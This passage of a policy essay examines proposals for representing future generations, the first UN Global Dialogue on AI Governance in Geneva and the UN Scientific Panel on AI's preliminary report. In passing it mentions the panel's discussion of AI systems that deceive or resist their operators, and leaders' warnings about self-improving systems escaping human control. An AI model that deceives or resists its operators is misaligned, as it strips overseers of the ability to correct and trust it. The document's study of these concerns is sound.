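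The model is exaggerated, since real generations overlap and most parents care about their children. Gardiner sees impure versions of the model in climate change and nuclear waste, among other problems. He regards the tyranny as a permanent threat, like a majority's power to oppress a minority, and thinks it needs a permanent remedy.

The convention would be a worldwide deliberative body that recommends new institutions or changes to old ones. In *Motivating (or Baby-Stepping Toward) a Global Constitutional Convention for Future Generation* (2019), Gardiner likened it to the American convention of 1787, a comparison MacAskill has also accepted for his own proposal. The convention would consider a very broad range of issues "at a foundational level" and aim mainly at permanent institutions. It would be partly accountable to other major institutions, which would in turn be accountable to it.

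Gardiner wants separate representatives for people who will live in different periods, spanning centuries at least and probably millennia. One delegate might speak for people born in the 2200s and another for people born in the 2900s. Unlike a single envoy, the two could disagree in public, though neither would know much about what the people they represent will value. He leaves open how to choose the delegates and how the convention would get its authority.

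By this standard, a UN envoy or high commissioner may be somewhat useful in the interim, but Gardiner calls such posts "woefully inadequate". He also argues that smaller reforms would lead to the convention he proposes. If every country gave its parliament a chamber for future generations, those chambers would have to coordinate on global threats. Sending delegates to a common meeting would more or less create the convention.

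### Planning methods or purposes

| Design | Who would take part | What they would discuss | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed Trusteeship Council | Governments and others, seats undecided | Global commons, public goods and risks | Advise |
| Commission under the Assembly | Governments, with others joining in | How to apply the Declaration | Give guidance |
| Oxford forum | Governments, experts and others | Methods, progress and neglected issues | Make statements and recommendations |
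| Constitutional convention | Representatives of different generations | How to restrain each generation's power over later ones | Recommend new institutions |

Governments in the commission and the Oxford forum would mostly have exchanged good practice in planning, though the forum would also have worked on neglected issues. The Trusteeship Council would have had more reason to discuss ultimate goals, because advising on the deep seabed involves considering whether to leave some of it permanently unmined, which better forecasting will not settle. Gardiner's convention would examine such goals most deeply, but it too would start with an aim, which is to protect later generations from earlier ones. Its delegates would discuss what purpose the future should serve only when they could not otherwise tell what to protect.

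Caney reports a different argument for a commission, which the Mary Robinson Foundation, a climate justice organisation, hinted at in 2017. The argument is that people in different cultures have competing visions of the future, and several commissioners can reflect these better than one official can. On this view, disagreement about the future is a reason to discuss it, whereas Guterres and the Oxford scholars argued mainly from the need to carry out a text.

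Who takes part also matters. Diplomats, who speak on instructions, would have filled most of the seats in Guterres's commission. Caney also discusses a global citizens' assembly, with members drawn by lot from around the world. They would not need to win elections or please donors, so they would be freer to change their minds. In a 2021 trial, 100 randomly selected people agreed a declaration for the climate summit in Glasgow. This shows that ordinary people from many countries can agree on a text, but because they were discussing climate policy, it doesn't show how they would handle a question about ultimate aims.

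### Objections to the convention

The most obvious objection is that powerful states would refuse. Gardiner expects national governments to lose some of their authority, and in 2024, 22 states declined to support setting aside Russia's amendment on non-intervention. He replies that the supremacy of nation-states is not preordained, and that their failure over climate change has already put it in question. This is a good reason to discuss the matter, but it leaves open who would convene the forum. In 2014 he hoped that "morally serious actors" would begin with a public call. They wouldn't need a UN mandate, but they would have no authority over governments.

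Gardiner gives more space to the political philosopher Anja Karnein, who also favours reform but thinks he goes too far. She worries that institutions with an open-ended task would lose focus, or would let living people's interpretations of future interests crowd out the real interests of present citizens. Gardiner answers that every institution can be biased or overreach, and that checks and transparency help. He adds that living people, unlike the unborn, can overturn an arrangement that harms them. This reply deals well with the danger to present citizens but does less about mistaken interpretations, because the people whom a delegate misrepresents will not be there to object.

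Karnein also thinks it is fairly clear which policies could do permanent, devastating harm, so bodies with specific goals would be enough. Gardiner finds this complacent. Scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer largely by luck, and politicians had heard about climate change by the mid-1960s, but it was not thoroughly investigated until much later. His objection is even stronger for moral mistakes, because if MacAskill is right that every age makes serious ones without noticing, a fixed list of dangers will omit them.

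Her third argument is that future people will be able to govern themselves. Gardiner points out that they will not be able to reverse everything earlier generations have done. If people this century make the melting of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets inevitable, the sea could rise by up to fifteen metres over the following centuries, and people in Florida in 2400 will not be able to stop it.

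Karnein accepts that it is wrong to cause a disaster that later people would permanently have to spend most of their creative energies averting. To show that this limit permits too much, Gardiner imagines a "squandering generation" that inherits a thriving economy and a fine environment. It could maintain both with little sacrifice, but it knowingly runs them down for its own consumption and leisure, stopping just short of Karnein's limit and leaving its successors to scrape by. Gardiner finds this outrageous and expects most readers to agree, though he does not offer a full theory of why it is wrong.

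Most readers probably will agree, and that counts against Karnein's line. But Gardiner has made the case easy by stipulating that these people are merely lazy and act on no principle, "such as a wish for simplicity". A generation might instead close most of its factories and let its motorways crumble because it sincerely believed that people live better with less. Its grandchildren would inherit a poorer and quieter country, and delegates to the convention would disagree about whether that was squandering or a gift. A rule against passing burdens to later generations could not settle the matter, because the delegates would first have to agree on what counts as a burden.

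## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In the Compact, states agreed to start an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, although they dropped an annual forum on future generations from the Declaration. On 26 August 2025 they adopted General Assembly resolution 79/325 by consensus, setting out how the Dialogue would work. The resolution also created the scientific panel on AI, whose members present a report at each session of the Dialogue. The Dialogue has a mandate, unlike the Envoy and the forum on future generations, and has met once, in Geneva in July 2026.

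### The terms of resolution 79/325

In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), states gave the Dialogue three tasks: to discuss international cooperation, to let countries learn from one another's experience, and to hold "open, transparent and inclusive discussions" about how to govern AI. On its website the United Nations describes it as a space to "deliberate" on AI's challenges, but that word does not appear in the resolution. States also attached a purpose. They want the discussions to help AI contribute to the SDGs and to close digital divides, and they list seven subjects:

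- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, such as developing countries' lack of computing power and skills;
- AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications";
- compatibility between countries' approaches to governing AI;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

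The third subject allows questions of value. A delegate could ask whether people should let machines bring up their children, which is an ethical question about AI that neither better evidence nor the existing goals would settle. But the purpose applies to the whole list, so other delegates could reasonably ask what it had to do with sustainable development.

However, the list is open-ended, because states introduced it with the word "including". For each session, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics. The two co-chairs could therefore give much of a session to ethics without a new resolution, if they could connect it to the stated purpose.

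The Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, and with it some of the hardest moral questions about the technology, including whether a machine should ever decide to kill someone. UN Geneva reported that Guterres still spoke about "killer robots" in his opening speech. Brazil's ambassador Guilherme Patriota noticed that the audience applauded this but not Guterres's longer remarks about children.

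The Dialogue also has practical limits. It can last at most two days a year, alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. It has no budget of its own, because states told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". Governments, companies and foundations may contribute if they do so publicly. The Secretary-General's office, two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office share the secretariat, but the co-chairs' own diplomats did much of the work. At the close of the first session, Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar thanked three colleagues who had worked on it for 249 days.

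The co-chairs write a summary after each session. Governments do not have to negotiate it line by line, so the co-chairs can record what participants disagreed about and why.

### Consultations and rankings

Tammsaar chaired the first Dialogue with Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN. For six months beforehand they held consultations online, in person and in writing. They received over 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent the largest share. The co-chairs also asked what the Dialogue should be, which existing initiatives it should build on and what it could add to them. Aneja and Gupta, who are otherwise critical, commend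 them for not taking its usefulness for granted.

Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. It is hard to tell from these rankings how much respondents cared about ethics. A completed form from the Centre for Communication Governance (2026), a research centre in Delhi, shows that respondents could choose up to four of the resolution's seven subjects as priorities for "urgent action". Ethics shared an option with AI's social, economic, cultural, linguistic and technical implications, so respondents could not choose ethics alone. They were also choosing what was urgent, and few questions about the next thousand years seem urgent compared with a lack of electricity.

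The co-chairs then grouped the seven subjects into four thematic discussions.

| Discussion | Subjects it covered | When it met |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | The "social, economic, ethical…" implications | 6 July, afternoon |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, data and models | 6 July, afternoon |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatible approaches | 7 July, morning |
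| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and oversight | 7 July, morning |

Almost 200 people and organisations submitted 366 expressions of interest in helping to lead these discussions, according to a letter from the co-chairs published on 8 June (United Nations, 2026). The first two discussions, one on ethics and culture and the other on capacity, met at the same time, so a government with one delegate in Geneva had to choose between them. Governments had already said which of the two topics mattered more to them.

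### What happened to the word "ethical"

In May 2026 the UN's website gave the first discussion a subtitle that listed all six of the resolution's "dimensions", including "ethical". By July the subtitle omitted that word. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* and the heading of the UN's transcript, *AI opportunities and implications*, both list only "social, economic, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions".

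The omission may well have been a slip. The UN still quoted the resolution's full wording under the shortened title. Two people on the podium read out versions that included ethics, and the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* also included it. In any case, the organisers could not have removed ethics from the mandate, because only states can change a resolution.

How the organisers ran the session matters more than its title. Rashid Khan, a technology entrepreneur who co-chaired it, asked participants to look at AI through social, economic, cultural and linguistic, technical, and environmental "lenses". He left out ethics but included the environment, which is not on the resolution's list. An official from the UN Environment Programme had made the case for it a few minutes earlier. An agency can evidently get a subject added by doing little more than asking, and nobody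 at the opening made a similar request for ethics.

### Who came to Geneva

Accounts of the attendance differ. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the closing session, Tammsaar says there were more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 member states. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives the same number of people but more than 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. It also counts over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The UN's website now gives 163 delegations too.

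The higher figures count registrations and the lower ones probably count attendees, so the lower ones are the better guide. About 30 of the 193 member states sent no delegation, although Tanner and colleagues write that all of them sat at the same table. Visas were one obstacle for individual participants. Richardson (2026), who attended for a network of religious groups, writes in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that African representatives complained about host countries often refusing visas to African experts.

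Sources also disagree about the role of the United States. It attended, and both Richardson and Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke on its behalf. She encouraged governments to adopt AI and to treat industry as a full partner. Aneja and Gupta refer to the country's "absence", though in the same paragraph they describe it as "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue.

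The United States kept its distance by sending an adviser to a meeting with more than 60 ministers. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that in February Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation to a summit in New Delhi, had said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Aneja and Gupta are therefore right about the political signal, but not about the attendance. American companies build many of the most capable AI systems, so a discussion of what those systems should be for will have less effect if the American government regards the exercise as illegitimate.

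### Statements or deliberation

On the first morning, participants heard the Panel's report and then speeches by ministers and others. Each thematic discussion began with introductory remarks and a panel, followed by statements from people who had signed up in advance. Ministers resumed their speeches on the second afternoon. The leaders of the thematic discussions then reported back in a session called the "Dialogue of Dialogues".

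Time was short throughout. One three-minute statement from each of the 163 delegations would take more than eight hours. López said at the end that she hoped there would be more time to hear all the speakers.

The UN's automatic transcript of the first thematic discussion shows that speakers had about three minutes at the lectern before the microphone switched itself off. Finland's representative was cut off as he began the second of his three points. About ten speakers did not appear when called. States and other participants took turns in the order of the speakers' list, so few replied to the person before them.

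Participants did disagree about national control over AI. Nick Ashton-Hart, a member of a UN working group on data, warned that countries seeking such control could have "too much of a good thing", because separate rules would break up the data and cooperation that good systems need. Later, Sri Lanka's envoy said it was imperative that countries be able to run AI that reflects their own priorities, cultures and languages. Each gave reasons, but neither addressed the other's. In his closing remarks, Khan reported that sovereignty and openness were "partners, not opposites". Patriota had argued something similar about data rules, but Ashton-Hart and the envoy had no chance to say whether they accepted Khan's conclusion.

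Jamila Venturini, from the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, rejected most speakers' assumption that AI is inevitable. She said that a few companies and countries were driving its development for their own economic interests. If she is right, people still have to decide how much AI they want and for what, which is a question about ends. The moderator, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had 25 minutes for five people. She thanked Venturini and asked the next panellist a different question.

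Later in the afternoon, Armenia's deputy minister for high-tech industry put his prepared speech aside. He said everyone kept repeating that countries must cooperate, but "cooperate on what?" He wanted them to be specific about "where we want to go and what we want to achieve". The meeting then moved on to another panel, whose moderator promised the audience "no more principles". The minister may only have meant that countries should choose some projects, but his question, taken literally, would be a good opening for a deliberation on long-term values.

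By the definition used here, the session was mostly a series of statements. Participants offered reasons, and some may have changed their minds, but the format gave them no chance to say so or to challenge one another. Three legal scholars, one of whom spoke at a side event, write in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues".

Conditions were better at events held around the Dialogue. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes how two research and advocacy groups brought participants together at the UN's Geneva headquarters immediately afterward. At a Geneva event in the same series, people split into four small groups under the Chatham House Rule, which allows them to repeat what they hear but not to reveal who said it. This makes it safer for an official to try out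 an unfamiliar idea. However, the groups talked about process. According to the Global Network Initiative, they concluded that the UN had created platforms for exchange without making clear how contributions affected the results.

Ashton-Hart's working group on data is another useful comparison. Its 54 members, half from governments and half from outside them, had met six times by July and produced a first draft of their report. Patriota, the chair, called their discussions very constructive. Data rules are a narrower subject than the future of humanity, and the group has not yet agreed on everything. But 54 people who meet repeatedly can answer one another's arguments, which several thousand people cannot do in two days.

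### Whose values AI should reflect

Speakers in the first discussion repeatedly raised culture and language. Gabon's digital economy minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, who co-chaired it with Khan, said AI was "largely shaped by Western culture and values" and saw an opportunity in adapting it to local ones. Sri Lanka's envoy argued that people will not trust advice from a system that speaks their language but does not recognise their traditions and values. The next day, a Russian deputy minister said his country had trained models on its national values and history, and offered to help others do the same.

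Estonia's president, Alar Karis, said that young Estonians find it convenient to switch to English, and that the country will lose its language unless AI systems work well in Estonian. Like the Welsh goal on language, this is a view about long-term value. Several speakers praised his remarks, but nobody asked how much a country should give up to keep a language alive, or whether the young people who prefer English are making a mistake.

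Nearly all the speakers treated each country's values as given and wanted AI developers to respect them. This is a fair demand, and meeting it might help keep many futures possible, as MacAskill wants, since a world with many living traditions has more to draw on than a world with one. But it requires only developers to change. It also gives governments a good deal of power over their citizens, because someone has to decide which of a country's conflicting values count as "national" before anyone can train a model on them.

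Religious views had a smaller place. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 1* gives the account of a participant who went to make sure that religion had a voice, and who found that speakers usually referred to it as "culture", "heritage" or "human flourishing". These words are easier for diplomats to share, but they leave out what believers claim about the purpose of human life, and people who disagree about that purpose would need to hear those claims.

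Participants were generally impatient with such questions. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that they called for a move "from abstract ethics to concrete implementation". Khan had said in the first discussion that countries lacked practical mechanisms, not principles, and Tammsaar repeated the point at the close. Their impatience is understandable, since many delegates came from places with few computers, unreliable power or no AI in their own languages, but it does mean that they regarded the goals as settled.

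In the final plenary, several leaders raised a subject closer to Ord's concerns. Richardson reports that they warned that the top AI companies were moving towards self-improving systems with less and less human control, and that they believed only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds. Creating such systems could be one of the irreversible steps that the long reflection is meant to precede. The leaders discussed this as a danger to prevent, and did not ask what humanity would want from such systems if it could build them safely.

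### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do much for development and has wide-ranging implications, and countries need capacity as well as access.
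- Unequal infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

The co-chairs mention ethics and culture in the first area, where they repeat the resolution's list of implications with "ethical" restored. Delegations can all agree that AI has ethical implications without agreeing on any particular one.

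The third area is harder to reconcile with what delegations said. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, or in those of Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. But the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted human-centred AI grounded in human rights law. The three scholars conclude that governments disagree on the need for an approach based on human rights.

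A statement that leaves out human rights is weak evidence that the governments endorsing it oppose them. Russia mentioned human rights in its own statement but also endorsed the capacity-building group's, which did not. Such an omission is not evidence of convergence either. Tammsaar had promised that the summary would reflect "both the convergence and the diversity of views", but the four areas do not explain why some governments begin with rights and others with development.

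The agreement on children is more solid. Kitty van der Heijden of UNICEF thought children's rights were one of the few things that all member states could probably support, and the Center on International Cooperation names their protection as a theme that stood out in the summary. But this agreement, like agreement on health or peace, reveals little about governments' ultimate aims.

### Reactions to the first session

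Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, make three main criticisms. The first is that the Dialogue assumed that more access to AI is desirable. This made it hard to ask who profits when the technology spreads, or whether it works well enough to help poor countries develop. They trace the assumption to the UN's general approach to technology, but it also appears in the resolution, where states made access and sustainable development part of the Dialogue's purpose.

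Their second complaint is that speakers seldom named the companies and governments responsible for the harms they discussed. They add that warfare was largely missing, though states had excluded military AI, so the co-chairs could hardly have put it on the agenda. Their third complaint is that the Dialogue has no power to turn discussion into commitments. They argue that many of AI's harms are already well documented and that the UN should move on to disclosure rules, accountability and enforceable red lines.

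The first and third criticisms are in tension. Asking whether poor countries need more AI would open the Dialogue's purpose to debate, whereas enforcing red lines requires people to have already agreed on what they are enforcing. Aneja and Gupta partly resolve this by proposing that the Dialogue separate issues that need more deliberation from well-understood harms. This division is sensible because it would protect time for open questions and prevent anyone from using them as an excuse to delay action on harms that people already understand.

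Civil society groups also wanted firmer results. They asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design and several other uses of AI, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. One of the proposed prohibitions, on AI that uses lethal force, probably lies outside the Dialogue's mandate.

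Others were more satisfied. In EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU called the session "a unique moment" because UN members had never before met specifically to discuss AI governance. Tanner and colleagues summarise an off-the-record discussion on 23 July at which several participants saw the results as mixed but encouraging. More than one thought that governments from the global South had their first real chance to influence the direction of AI governance. López recalled a small country's representative saying, "We are here not to be a footnote." Others at the July meeting found the Geneva discussions abstract and the way forward unclear.

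Wide participation is an achievement, and a deliberation on humanity's values would need it more than most meetings do, because a handful of rich countries could not credibly settle what everyone's descendants should inherit. The Center on International Cooperation points out that universal membership gives the process legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. That is a serious problem for a negotiation, but a smaller one for a deliberation, since participants do not have to agree.

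### Adding a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly like the one Caney discusses would be one way to get round the format's limits. Aneja and Gupta make a related proposal for recurring regional meetings with the resources to influence the Dialogue's priorities, and a formal route for evidence from affected communities. Their participants would be people with direct experience of AI's effects, while choosing an assembly's members by lot would bring in people with no prior stake in the subject.

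The resolution allows for a citizens' assembly, though it does not provide for one. States opened the Dialogue to "all relevant stakeholders", invited private donations and let the co-chairs choose the topics. The two-day limit applies only to the Dialogue itself, so citizens could meet for months beforehand and then present their reasons in the plenary.

The citizens' influence would be the weak point. Unless the co-chairs gave the citizens a place on the programme and asked governments to respond to their conclusions, those conclusions would have the same standing as any one of the 1,500 written submissions. Donations would also raise the same questions as private money for the Envoy would have, although here donors would have to disclose what they gave.

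### New York in May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside an annual UN forum on science and technology for the SDGs. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its co-chairs on 16 October 2026. They will choose the main topics.

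They also have a task that López and Tammsaar did not. Paragraph 8 of the resolution requires them to hold consultations between governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The co-chairs must consider earlier summaries and contributions from others, but only governments will decide on the common understandings. States will use the result in their review of the Compact and in "further discussions". The resolution does not make the common understandings binding or require the Assembly to adopt them, and its only deadline is that they must be ready for the review.

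This is the closest the Dialogue comes to a negotiated outcome. An agreement on "priority areas" would mainly coordinate what governments do next, and capacity-building will probably rank high, since governments put it first in 2026. A state could still propose, as one priority, that future sessions discuss which decisions about AI would be hard to reverse and what people should settle before making them. A sentence to that effect would give later co-chairs good authority to put the subject on the agenda. But any determined opponent could block it, and the United States has already rejected global AI governance as a whole.

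The negotiation may also make the meeting less open. Delegates who expect to bargain over a text have a reason to guard their positions, even in discussions that are not part of the negotiation. Tammsaar has asked participants to come to New York with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restated principles. Doumba likewise wants each priority to have a name, a date and a budget. If participants do this, they will have more to report but less time to consider the purpose of their commitments.

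### When the mandate may lapse

In paragraph 12, states decided that the General Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue the Dialogue's terms of reference during the review of the Compact, at its 82nd session. That session opens in September 2027 and runs for a year. Tanner and colleagues write that the New York meeting coincides with the review, but the meeting is in May 2027, during the 81st session, so it will end at least four months before the review can begin.

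Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution is less definite. States decided to hold the Dialogue "annually" and gave no end date, but they named host conferences only for 2026 and 2027. A government that wanted it to continue could argue that a third session is due in Geneva in 2028 unless states decide otherwise. An opponent could reply that paragraph 12 would be pointless if the Dialogue continued automatically. The UN would struggle to organise a third session while states disagreed about whether to hold one, so the Dialogue could end after New York without a vote to close it.

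States that want to renew the Dialogue will have another reason to reopen its terms, because the purpose they gave it in 2025 depends on the SDGs, which expire in 2030.

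## The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

In resolution 79/325, states also set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They may reconsider the terms of both the Panel and the Dialogue at the same review. The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they are freer than the diplomats in Geneva to change their minds. But states asked them to summarise research, and so far they have left questions of value to the Dialogue.

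### One report a year

The UN General Assembly asked the Panel for "evidence-based scientific assessments" that synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its main product is an annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", and its co-chairs take questions from the Assembly up to twice a year. According to UN News (2026), the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

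States first considered a broader task for the Panel. Under the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which drew on consultations held that January and February, the Panel would have given early warnings about new technologies and started some research of its own. The zero draft of March still mentioned "undertaking analysis". Commenting on that draft, the business group ICC (2025) asked states to make clear that the Panel would do no new research and only summarise existing findings. The final wording is close to that request.

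The phrase "evidence-based" was in both the elements paper and the zero draft, and *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), in which a group at Oxford proposed its own design, quoted it. The second revision of June 2025, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, omits the phrase and refers only to "scientific assessments". Negotiators restored it in the United Nations' third revision of 24 June and kept it from then on, but the drafts do not show who wanted it back.

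An evidence-based assessment has to rest on findings that other people can check. The panel could therefore report evidence about values, such as a survey of which decisions people in different countries would refuse to hand over to a machine, but not simply the future its 40 members would like. Whether it could assess philosophical arguments is less clear. Universities publish many of them, so they are "existing research" in the ordinary sense, but a delegate could object that an argument is not evidence.

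The return of the phrase probably made little practical difference, because the second revision already required the work to be scientific, draw on existing research and avoid prescription. Of these requirements, being "non-prescriptive" most restricts what the Panel can say about long-term values. It may report that people disagree about what AI should be for, but it may not say who is right.

### Who the members are

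Negotiators considered several ways of choosing members. In the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts, and the Assembly would have elected 40 advisers to assist them. The Oxford group wanted a council of 40 member states alongside the experts. Under the May 2025 plan, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a separate committee of 20 would have appointed the members. States would have nominated and elected half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half.

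Under the simpler final procedure, Guterres held an open call for candidates and recommended a list of 40, which needed the Assembly's approval. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. States asked for "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields", an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of men and women. Philosophy could count as a related field, but nothing required Guterres to include a philosopher.

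States had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States forced a vote on the appointments. The Associated Press reported in February 2026 that the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Most American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American representative called the Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

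The vote shows that the United States cannot stop the Panel by objecting to it, but also that the Panel has little room for controversy. The American government called even a summary of the science overreach, before the members had written anything. It would hardly be more welcoming if they discussed what humanity should value.

The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The co-chairs they elected are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa said at a press conference on 1 July 2026 that the panel included physicists, doctors, economists, computer scientists, a philosopher and a journalist.

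The philosopher is Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian at the University of Vienna who writes about the ethics of technology. A few members from other disciplines also study ethical problems. Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, works on fairness in algorithms, and Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics studies children's lives and rights online. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) lists "policy ethics" among the areas that the members cover. The Beyond GDP group had no philosophers. One among 40 members may be enough for a panel that reports on a technology, but would be very few for an inquiry into what people should want from that technology.

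### How the members reached agreement

UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records Bengio and Ressa explaining their methods to the General Assembly on 19 June. The members divided into seven working groups, including one on "cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety". They met in person in Madrid in April and otherwise held two or three online meetings a week. Ressa later said that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

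At the end, each member could refuse to endorse the text and have the disagreement stated in the report, but no single member could block publication. Nobody dissented. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", admitting that people who must agree "build toward the center".

This is a sensible way to establish facts that governments will find hard to dismiss. It is less suitable for questions of value, where a clear account of why people differ may be the most useful product. Ressa told the Assembly that putting 40 brilliant people together does not make agreement easy but "makes disagreement more precise". People who later deliberate on values would want that precision, but the members' method tends to leave the sharpest disagreements out of the published text.

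### Flourishing and autonomy in the Preliminary Report

The panel's members published their first findings on 1 July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, and a fuller report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The most promising place to look for a discussion of values is the section on flourishing and autonomy, but neither word appears after the heading, and the members write instead about languages, children, chatbot companions and mental health.

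Much of what they found is alarming whatever one's view of a good life. For example, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are also spreading quickly.

The members report that chatbot companions can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human contact does, but can also encourage dependency and manipulation. They would like better evidence on both effects. Even if developers removed the dangers and the relief lasted, people could agree about how a chatbot affected a lonely man's mood and still disagree about whether it was good for him. Some would think he had found company, while others would think he had lost the important experience of being known by another person.

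The members return to flourishing in their list of evidence gaps, writing that evidence on it is "still emerging". They say existing studies capture snapshots, such as documented harms or how long people use a product, and do not follow the effects over time. That criticism is fair, but the members treat the gap as one that more data would fill. Researchers must first decide what to count as flourishing, as with the measures of progress beyond GDP.

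The members make a similar assumption about AI systems that don't do what people want. They write that concerns about alignment arise when a system's behaviour "diverges from human goals and values". They discuss at length how systems deceive or resist their operators, but not which human goals and values the systems should follow when these conflict. They also observe that AI models mainly reflect the cultural assumptions of English speakers and rich countries. Like many speakers in Geneva, they want the models to represent more cultures.

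The report hardly mentions future generations. On 19 June, Indonesia's delegate asked how the Panel dealt with "the intergenerational perspective", meaning differences between baby boomers, millennials and younger people. Ressa replied that the report did not treat the subject separately, and mentioned a finding that lessons about AI should suit different age groups.

### Openings for a wider task

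In the report's "Scope of mandate" section, the members exclude only military uses of AI, because the resolution does. It is unclear whether they think ethics and values are part of their task or simply had no reason to mention them.

They also come close to proposing a new forum. They call platforms for "structured dialogue" between leading AI developers, governments and scientists "critical", and they consider existing venues, from the AI summits to the technical standards bodies, too narrow and irregular. They describe a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for holding these talks continuously and including every country.

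A continuous forum would avoid the Dialogue's two-day limit. But the members are thinking about how to manage AI, since the passage comes at the end of a section on governance and reliability. Their list of participants also leaves out the public, religious groups and anyone else mainly interested in what AI should be for.

The Panel's members write that they will take account of the Dialogue's results and are ready "to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This offer cannot enlarge their mandate, but a state that wanted to use the Panel differently could cite it. So far no state has asked for anything on values. The European Union suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including education, cybersecurity and human well-being. The members' own list includes the environment, child safety, courts, financial markets and space.

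### Why the co-chairs make no recommendations

Several governments wanted the Panel to go further than its mandate allows. On 19 June the Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China made a similar request on its own behalf. India called for "strict adherence" to the terms states had agreed, and Switzerland said drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's role.

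Bengio sided with India and Switzerland. He said recommendations would quickly politicise the Panel and make it hard to keep bias out of the facts. The Dialogue would take the evidence and add "the preferences and values and choices of different countries". He gave a more philosophical reason at the July press conference, saying that when truth is mixed with "preferences, like values, wishes", "the truth gets distorted".

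Ressa's reason was that a report that prescribes nothing is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". An AFP reporter objected that climate scientists had spent years explaining their findings without recommending anything, and that this approach had not worked. Bengio answered that members could still campaign as individuals, as he and Ressa do.

The co-chairs are right that a panel known for its opinions would find it harder to persuade governments of its facts. But their division of labour depends on the Dialogue taking up values. The Dialogue has not yet discussed the question Bengio leaves to it, and most speakers in Geneva treated each country's values as given.

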